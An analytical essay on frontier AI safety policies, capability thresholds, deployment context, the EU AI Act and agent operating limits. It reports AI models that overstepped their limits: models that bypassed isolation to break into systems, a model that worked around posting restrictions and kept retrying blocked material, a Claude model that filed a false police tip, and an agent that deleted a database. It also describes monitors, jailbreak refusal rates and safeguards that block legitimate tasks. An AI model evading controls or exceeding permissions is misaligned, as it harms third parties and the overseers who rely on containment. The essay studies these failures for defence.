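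If a model crosses a capability threshold, OpenAI identifies how the harm could occur in the planned deployment and chooses safeguards for each route. It considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. To stop malicious users, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor for abuse, or limit access to people it trusts. To limit a misaligned model, it can have people and other AI systems oversee the model's actions, or withhold the permissions the model would need to cause the harm. The framework also requires a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a minimum result, which OpenAI calls an efficacy threshold.

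An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the remaining risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Their test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Unlike the integrity levels for industrial safety systems, this phrase specifies no probability. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would suffice.

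### The policies in force in December 2026

| Company | Policy | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Four separate thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | High and Critical, in each of three areas |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Critical capability levels, set separately for each area of risk |

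All three companies have a threshold for automating AI research, which makes their standards easier to compare. Google's wording here comes from version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025.

| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
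| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | A model can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost |

A model that could do all this research at three times the cost of human staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. Anthropic's condition for faster progress also looks easier to meet than OpenAI's, since it requires a doubling rather than a fivefold speed-up, but the companies measure from different baselines. OpenAI uses the pace of progress in 2024, while Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant AI contributions to the research.

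Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In the example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

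Even a precise threshold can be hard to test. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold set in an earlier version of the policy. But it said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Until February 2026, Anthropic linked its capability thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. It also committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

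For each threshold, the current policy recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, instead of specifying a numbered level. For example, a developer whose model could help novices make known types of weapons should argue that the model will not make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This leaves room for new methods, but Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. It has kept one concrete minimum for its own models, which must have safeguards at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3 protections". These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model.

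OpenAI's framework classifies a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing danger and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release. Models with Critical capability also need them during development, and the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

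In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and to reflect the environments in which models operate. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical categories. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, uses legal thresholds for computing power, which the Preparedness Framework does not depend on.

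### Where the policies consider deployment

All three policies are based on more than capability. In Anthropic's table, the "Capability or usage threshold" for high-stakes settings depends on both capability and usage. An AI system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and deceive people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a global catastrophe.

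The same model could therefore be above this threshold in one deployment and below it in another. Anthropic expects the row to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively in their own work, since those could interfere with the training of later models or with evidence about their safety. A copy that only writes product descriptions for a shop would have no opportunity to do either. Anthropic expects the row may later apply to AI in government.

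OpenAI considers deployment mainly after it has measured capability. It assesses how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", given its safeguards. OpenAI may have to reassess an unchanged model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). High cyber capability also triggers safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale.

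Google DeepMind considers the scope of deployment in its assessment. A release to a few vetted testers could therefore pose an acceptable risk even if a public release of the same model would not.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, several OpenAI models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal cybersecurity test. They broke into some research systems at OpenAI and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the model most responsible was for research only and that OpenAI had not planned to release it. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

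OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

A model reaches the Critical tier in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. It also reaches that tier if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

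Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have encountered those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it escaped a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

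These successes are strong evidence of capability, though they don't show how often Astra would succeed against other targets. The threshold refers to many systems, but the published expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI must also have relied on judgement. Given the possible harm, it was reasonable not to wait for a larger sample.

In the same post, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the framework's halt rule never stopped all work on the model. The company did delay its largest planned training run until 28 August, and it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

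As one safeguard, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would be a poor defence, because an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check for abuse, along with stricter limits and wider monitoring for accounts it considers risky.

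OpenAI also tested whether Astra would exceed its authority without a malicious user. Testers gave the model extremely difficult or impossible hacking tasks and left it an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate is unclear because the post does not give the number of tests.

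Another safeguard is to monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own safety document reported that such monitoring is substantially less effective on Astra. Astra may both behave better than its predecessor and be harder to check.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. Astra was first released to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access within days, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions was narrower, starting with a small group of testers and expanding later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

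Safeguards against catastrophe can make a model less reliable at ordinary work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but in software that uses Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops. If the safeguards stopped one legitimate task in 200, even an agent that never made a mistake would complete only 99.5% of its tasks.

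### One Anthropic model with two kinds of access

Anthropic went further in separating access from capability when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two models are the same underlying model.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Generally available | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, by application |
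| Safeguards | Strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology | Different safeguards, suited to approved work in these fields |

The tiers share one underlying model, so testing its best performance can't explain why they differ. Each tier sets who can use the model's abilities and for what purpose. A request to analyse a dangerous software flaw might come from a criminal or from the engineer who has to fix it. If Anthropic knows nothing about the user, blocking the request for both is safer, but it also prevents useful work.

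Anthropic had planned for this choice since at least October 2024, when it described a system of tiered access. It would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the intended use to compensate for relaxing the standard safeguards. Anthropic's current policy also allows it to exempt trusted users from the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

Vetting reduces the number of potential attackers, but each approved organisation becomes a more valuable target. Someone who steals an approved researcher's password could get answers that Fable would refuse. The developer still needs to monitor approved users and be able to withdraw their access quickly.

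### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers training and testing it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
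| Internal use | Employees using it for real work | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Outside people and organisations | Alignment training, classifiers and investigations after the event |

**Research.** A model in training may not yet have learned to behave safely, so OpenAI relies on containing it. It trains frontier models behind three layers of isolation. Sandboxes limit what each program can do, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computers, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which could reveal weaknesses that human testers would miss.

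Research can be more dangerous than public use even though it involves far fewer people. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem in one experiment, many more than most customers would run. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards.

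**Internal use.** Employees then start using the model outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and OpenAI's source code, internal systems and Slack messages. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can now directly affect how the company builds and runs its products. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. Some tests replay records of employees' past work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reflects ordinary use better than artificial puzzles do. For most employees who use Codex, an automatic reviewer also checks potentially risky actions and can send them back to the user.

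Public release sharply increases the number of users and tasks, and some users will deliberately try to cause harm. OpenAI runs more safety tests before release, and outside organisations also test its most capable models. After release, the company looks for abuse across multiple accounts. A person who splits a forbidden project among several accounts might make only harmless-looking requests from each. An investigation can connect these requests, but it may do so only after the person has received some help.

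The three stages serve some of the same purpose for models as operating conditions do for cars. When an employee connects Astra to Slack, its capability stays the same, but it could do more damage. However, the stages are broad. Public release covers both a student asking for help with an essay and a company giving an agent access to its customer database.

### What the tiers measure

A model's tier depends on what it could do, or help people do, in a few extremely dangerous areas. The tier does not set an acceptable error rate for any ordinary job. A retailer cannot use Astra's Critical designation to estimate how often the model would pay an invalid refund. A weaker model could be below every threshold and still make too many mistakes to set drug doses.

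The companies handle ordinary mistakes separately. OpenAI graded Operator for dangerous abilities and, in a different test, found 13 errors in 100 everyday tasks. Anthropic likewise limits its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on social effects.

Under the harm formula, the same model can need two very different assessments. In the refund job, the retailer can count errors and estimate what each one costs. In a rare, deliberate attack, the number of attempts depends on who gains access, and success can be more dangerous than failure. An improvement that reduces harm from refund errors may increase harm from attacks by also making the model better at exploiting software.

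### Numerical targets for safeguards

OpenAI has published numerical targets for some safeguards, mainly for how quickly people and systems should respond to a problem. In August, it set out two time limits for its monitoring during training and testing. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives another time limit for the system that stops models in its research facilities.

| Action | Target |
|---|---|
| Send an alert after monitoring picks up concerning activity | 30 minutes |
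| Establish that a highest-priority alert is false, or pause the activity | 30 minutes |
| Stop the model's output after a decision to intervene | 35 seconds |

If each step took the maximum time, the model could continue for just over an hour after the monitoring system detected the activity. At ten actions a minute, an agent would take about 600 more actions in that time. The hour doesn't include the time before detection. The 35-second limit is useful, but it covers only the last and shortest part of the response.

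A lapse in September showed how long the earlier steps can take. An agent in training found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. If the alert counted as highest priority, the team missed its 30-minute target by a wide margin. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

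Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used about 20% as much as the monitored models did. This estimate does not measure the share of dangerous actions the monitor catches.

The policies contain few comparable targets for how often a safeguard must work. Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in testing, but OpenAI gave no minimum that the model had to reach. Anthropic requires its classifiers to be at least as robust as an earlier version but does not state a maximum failure rate. Such a rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the attackers are, how many attempts they get and what other safeguards they face.

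## Whether capability thresholds ignore the deployment context

The same model can run a shop's refund agent and an agent connected to a power station's controls. A capability threshold puts the model in the same tier for both jobs, so critics consider it a poor guide to danger. Their charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on its use, its affordances and its permissions as well as on its capability.
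2. Capability alone decides when a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.
3. The policies are therefore too strict for a strong model in a confined setting and too lax for a weaker model with wide access.

Affordances are the tools, resources and connections an AI system can use to affect the world. Permissions are what its operator authorises it to do with them. The refund agent's link to the payment system is an affordance, and its authority to pay up to $100 without approval is a permission.

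Suppose a strong model would succeed in half of its attempts to break into a server, but a barrier keeps it off the internet in 999 out of 1,000 runs. If it makes one attempt per run, it breaks in an average of once every 2,000 runs. A weaker model that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, but has open internet access and also makes one attempt per run, is 20 times as likely to break in during any given run. A capability threshold could still flag only the strong model.

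### Why the setting matters

Safety engineers have long assumed the first premise. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers judge a self-driving car within its operational design domain, and calls this "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", meaning that researchers study whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of which product uses it.

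Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a framework for judging an AI system by its setting. They address loss of control, where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They focus on three factors outside the model because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

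| Factor | What to establish | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Whether the setting is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems | A wrong refund might also corrupt the stock records |
| Affordances | Whether the task needs each tool, and what harm the tool could do | The agent needs the payment system but not staff email |
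| Permissions | The least authority that is enough for the task, and the risks of reducing human oversight | The agent may refund the original card but not a new one |

A hospital or a power company could work through this list without knowing exactly what its model can do. But the framework does not quantify the risk, so two organisations could disagree about how much access is too much. The three factors also depend partly on capability. Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more tools or authority.

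In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the related argument that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. A phishing email is an ordinary email that leads to a malicious web page or attachment. A model asked to write a message about an urgent deadline has no information about what the email will link to or attach, so it can't distinguish a fraudster from a manager. If one such request in 10,000 came from a fraudster, refusing them all would turn away 9,999 honest users to hinder one attack.

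They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of a would-be attacker's questions are about ordinary biology, and much of the difficulty lies in physical work that a model can't do. They also argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing tools already allow. On that basis, they judged that open models that search for software flaws add little risk. That judgement does not apply to the strongest models of 2026, since Astra found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software during a single test.

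The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents, and they accept that a few kinds of output, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting. They also want testers to give early warning when AI becomes able to automate a complex cyberattack from start to finish. A capability threshold can serve as that warning, so their argument counts against calling a model safe because it passed its tests, but not against using thresholds in this way.

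Cullen O'Keefe argued in a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the deployment context. This is a better general rule than treating safety as always or never a property of the model. Training a model to refuse requests for abuse images makes sense in every deployment, but only the retailer can decide whether its refund agent needs access to staff email.

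### What the thresholds assume about access

The second premise is only partly true. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how people use a system, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider the planned deployment when they judge the remaining risk. Koessler and colleagues note that the safety commitments 16 companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul already listed deployment contexts among the things that could define a threshold.

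Even a pure capability test assumes that the model has the tools and access it needs. OpenAI describes Astra's Critical ability in cybersecurity as something the model can do "with the right tools and access". That assumption is realistic for a skilled attacker, who will supply the tools, but it overstates the danger from a copy that can only answer questions about a shop's opening hours.

In 2026, OpenAI also began to consider both a model's capability and its affordances, such as access to tools, in its own research. It had previously focused its monitoring on internal use and frontier training, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In August, it said it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to any use with tools. OpenAI also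 plans to make its Preparedness Framework reflect operating environments, and so concedes part of the criticism that capability thresholds ignore deployment context.

A rule that requires monitoring only when a model is both strong and has tools avoids spending money on monitoring a strong model without tools. But it doesn't cover a weak model with many tools, because such a model never meets the capability condition.

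Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a developer has little incentive to test its own model by building the most powerful attack it can, because it may discover a danger that it can't remove. They would rather have outsiders lead this testing. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest tier, which is a counterexample, but the company also judged its safeguards good enough for release, so the finding did not keep the model off the market.

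### Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Analysts then model the ways an ability could lead to that harm and set the capability threshold at the level beyond which the risk would exceed the limit.

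The result depends on who can use the model. Suppose a government will tolerate one extra catastrophic attack per century, or 0.01 a year. Then

tolerable rise in each group's chance of success = 0.01 ÷ (hostile groups with access each year × share that get past the safeguards)

| Release | Hostile groups with access | Share that get past the safeguards | Tolerable rise in each group's chance of success |
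|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted organisations only | 1 | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Public, on the developer's servers | 50 | 10% | 0.2 points |
| Published weights | 50 | 100% | 0.02 points |

With these invented numbers, a threshold designed for public release on the developer's servers would be 50 times too strict for vetted users and 10 times too lax for published weights. No single threshold suits all three releases, which supports the criticism that capability thresholds ignore the deployment context.

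However, nobody can count hostile groups in advance, and if there were ten times as many, every limit in the last column would fall to a tenth of its value. But testers can give a model a fixed set of attack tasks and count how many it completes. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable for now, so they recommend that companies make decisions mainly by capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set those capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved.

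This is a good reason to measure capability, but it doesn't justify leaving the assumption about access unstated. A company could publish each threshold along with the kind of release it had in mind, how many attackers it expected, and what share of them it thought its safeguards would stop. Outsiders could then see when a change in access had made the threshold too lax.

### Access that widens after release

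Developers can also reply that they can't foresee or control every use of a general-purpose model. Operator could spend Geoffrey Fowler's money once he logged it in to his grocery accounts, though its capability had not changed. OpenAI could not have listed those accounts in a risk assessment beforehand. A safeguard based on the model's capabilities at least applies wherever the developer can enforce it, even when the developer doesn't know where the model will be used.

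The possibility of theft strengthens this reply. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring or limits, so offering the model only to trusted customers no longer protects anyone. A company should therefore guard the weights according to what a thief could do with them, even if the model's intended use is modest.

Publishing the weights gives up the same controls on purpose. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out how developers should handle this. The framework is the work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models. It recommends judging risk by four factors together:

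- the deployment environment, including its rules and oversight
- the threat sources, such as criminals, misaligned models and human error
- the model's enabling capability, meaning what it could do without extra safeguards
- society's resilience, or how well it can withstand and recover from the harm

The deployment context is part of the threshold, so the same model can be above or below it depending on how well prepared society is. But the environment is largely unknown for published weights, because anyone can download the model, retrain it and use it in a hospital, a bank or a private project. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a model on its developer's servers. They would also measure an open-weight model's capabilities after a well-resourced attacker has modified it, because users can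 often remove its safety training with a little fine-tuning.

They do not say how much lower the threshold should be. In the invented example, publication removed safeguards that had stopped 90% of hostile groups, so the tolerable rise fell to a tenth of what it had been. If publication also attracted more attackers, the tolerable rise would be smaller still. Publication may help defenders too, since they can inspect the model and run it on their own computers. The framework allows developers to raise thresholds later if such efforts work.

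Caution is especially reasonable here because nobody can recall published weights. A company that underestimates the danger of a hosted model can restrict access the next day. Z.AI used this flexibility by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. It first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This sequence can reveal problems while the developer can still act on them, but it can't show how people will modify the model afterwards.

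Z.AI's support for stricter capability triggers is notable because it has a commercial interest in being able to publish its models. The framework relies on an overall judgement of the four factors instead of a separate test for each, which leaves developers plenty of room to decide in their own favour.

### How far confinement protects against a strong model

The claim that thresholds are too strict for a confined model depends on the confinement working. Several incidents in 2026 make that harder to assume.

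OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of a machine learning exercise only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the exercise's own instructions, which were to post them on a public website, and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have prevented this. In another, it kept trying to get material that a security check had blocked, using a series of steps that each looked acceptable on its own.

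OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks, though such a short period of limited use is weak evidence about rare failures.

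The case supports both sides. The critics are right that the setting mattered, because the model behaved acceptably in shorter tests and badly when it had hours to persist. But the same restrictions had been enough for earlier models, which gave up on posting the results of the exercise when they couldn't find a way out. A barrier that confines a weaker model may not confine a stronger one. If the strong model in the opening example got past its barrier in one run in ten, instead of one in 1,000, it would break into the server once in 20 runs, making it five times as dangerous as the weaker model with open access.

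Confinement can also fail through human error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. As is standard for such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the public versions, so the company was relying heavily on the isolation.

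Anthropic took time to find all of the incidents. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. A misconfiguration could have connected a weak model to the internet just as easily, but a strong model can do much more with an accidental connection.

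A research cluster is also an environment, with its own tools and connections, and a model can do harm there before it has any customers. This helps to justify OpenAI's rule that Critical models need safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI had never planned to release the model most responsible for July's break-in at Hugging Face.

Policies should still give developers credit for strong confinement. A developer that can show its barriers hold against the model in question has lowered the risk, and a policy that ignored this would discourage companies from building them. But the evidence has to come from escape attempts by a model at least as capable, since a clean record with weaker models proves little.

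### A small model with wide access

An incident from the same summer clearly illustrates the other half of the conclusion, that thresholds are too lax for weaker models. Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, under ASL-2, a lower level of safeguards than its stronger models required at the time. On 18 July 2026, the model was running an automated exercise in which, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

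Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site had not given one. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

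Filling in a web form takes very little capability, so no sensible capability threshold would have prevented this incident. The important facts were that the model could reach a real police site and that its instructions left it free to submit the form. A stronger model might have understood that a false tip could hurt a grieving family or waste detectives' time, so more capability might have made the incident less likely.

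Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw, or worked around restrictions on data and browsing. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier security incidents. These are examples, so they can't show how often such actions occur.

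Anthropic's response fits the critics' view of where the problem lay. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This restricts strong and weak models alike. Anthropic is also changing its training to make similar behaviour less likely, which should help when a model needs the internet for its work.

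### How the EU AI Act combines use and capability

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by use and has separate tiers for general-purpose models.

| Tier | What puts a system or model in it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Certain uses, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use the system for them |
| High-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or a safety role in a regulated product | Risk management, human oversight, and standards of accuracy and documentation |
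| Systems with transparency duties | Talking to people or generating artificial content | Disclosure that AI is involved |
| General-purpose models | Ability to do a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Especially powerful capabilities | Testing, reduction of severe risks, incident reports and security |

A simple program that ranks job applicants can face strict rules even though it is no threat to national security. A very powerful model has duties before anyone has chosen a use for it. If a company gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose that the original maker did not intend, the company takes on the maker's legal duties for that system. This is a sensible way to handle unforeseen uses, because it gives responsibility to whoever changed the use.

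The EU AI Act presumes that a model has especially powerful capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models for closer examination. The Act partly allows for this imperfection. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can put a model below the limit in the same category, based on factors such as how many users it has and which tools it can use.

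The Act does not set a maximum error rate for either kind of tier. For high-risk systems, it requires the remaining risk to be one the provider can judge acceptable. Its list of uses also leaves out some agents. The list includes certain AI systems that police use to assess evidence, but not an agent that sends police a false tip. It also doesn't include an office assistant with access to a firm's bank account and all its email, unless the firm also uses the assistant for a listed purpose such as hiring.

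The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Models already on the market were given two more years to comply. The Commission could enforce those duties from August 2026. The main rules for high-risk systems were also due that month, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, the tier based on capability takes effect more than two years before the main tier based on use.

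### Which version of the charge survives

The criticism that capability thresholds ignore the deployment context mostly fails for thresholds on catastrophic misuse. An attacker chooses the setting, supplies the tools and looks for the weakest protection, so the developer has good reason to assume unfavourable conditions. Capability is also the part of the risk that the developer can test before release. However, the table of three releases shows that a threshold can be badly wrong if access differs from what its designers assumed. Developers can correct this without abandoning capability as the trigger, by stating the assumption and reassessing the model when access changes.

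The critics are right that capability tiers are no guide to everyday unreliability, but developers never designed them to be one. Anyone who concludes that a model is safe to give wide access because it falls below the threshold is making a mistake.

The objection is most serious for accidents between these extremes. An agent that deleted a hospital's patient records could contribute to several deaths, and the harm would still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe. The agent would need only ordinary competence and permission to delete files, so its permissions would be a much better guide to the danger than its capability tier. The developer usually can't check those permissions, because the hospital decides which records the agent can reach and whether to back them up.

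## Operating limits for software agents

A hospital that connects an agent to its patient records needs a way to write down what the agent may do there. The operational design domain (ODD) is a natural model because a software agent, like a self-driving taxi, can be safe in some conditions and dangerous in others. For an agent, the conditions are the data it can read, the commands it can run and the people who can give it instructions, rather than roads and weather.

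### Khlaaf's ODD for AI

In 2023 Khlaaf proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) from cars to all AI systems. She argued that most assessments examine a model's general properties without specifying a deployment environment, which makes the risks of a general-purpose model too numerous to evaluate. Aviation regulators avoid this problem because they certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

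Her ODD has five categories. The last column applies them to the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database.

| Category | What it covers | Lemkin's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, finance or law | Software development |
| Users and agents | Users, reviewers, and people whose data the system holds | Lemkin, and the executives listed in the database |
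| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, source code or an interface | Commands to the live database |
| Protected characteristics | Race, age, disability and similar traits | None apparent |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power | Customer records |

An assessor looks for what could go wrong in each category and combination of categories, and records each hazard with its trigger and possible effects. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf's template assigns 2B (critical and probable) to the hazard that a skin cancer classifier will miss cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresent darker skin. The developer then adds safeguards and rescores the hazards until no unacceptable risk remains.

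In Lemkin's case, the code freeze and the warnings in capital letters were meant to make destructive commands less frequent, while a separate test database would have reduced the damage they caused.

The scores are only as accurate as the frequency estimates, and Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem. Her categories are also better for finding hazards than for setting limits, since none of them limits how much an agent may spend or how long it may run. She encourages organisations to add their own categories, and they need to add several for an agent.

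### A specification for a refund agent

The retailer could write the limits for its refund agent like this:

| Item | Limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Refunds on orders from the past 60 days | The refund tool rejects older orders |
| Users | Customers who have signed in | The tool requires a verified customer number |
| Data | That customer's orders and the refund policy | Database permissions |
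| Tools | Order lookup, refunds to the original card, messages to the customer | The retailer connects no other tools |
| Transaction size | $100 per refund and $30,000 an hour in total | The payment system |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel any refund for 24 hours | The payment system holds the money |
| Session length | 20 actions or 15 minutes | The program that runs the agent ends the session |
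| Stopping | Two failed tool calls, an unfamiliar currency, or a threat of legal action | Code for the first two conditions, the model's judgement for the third |

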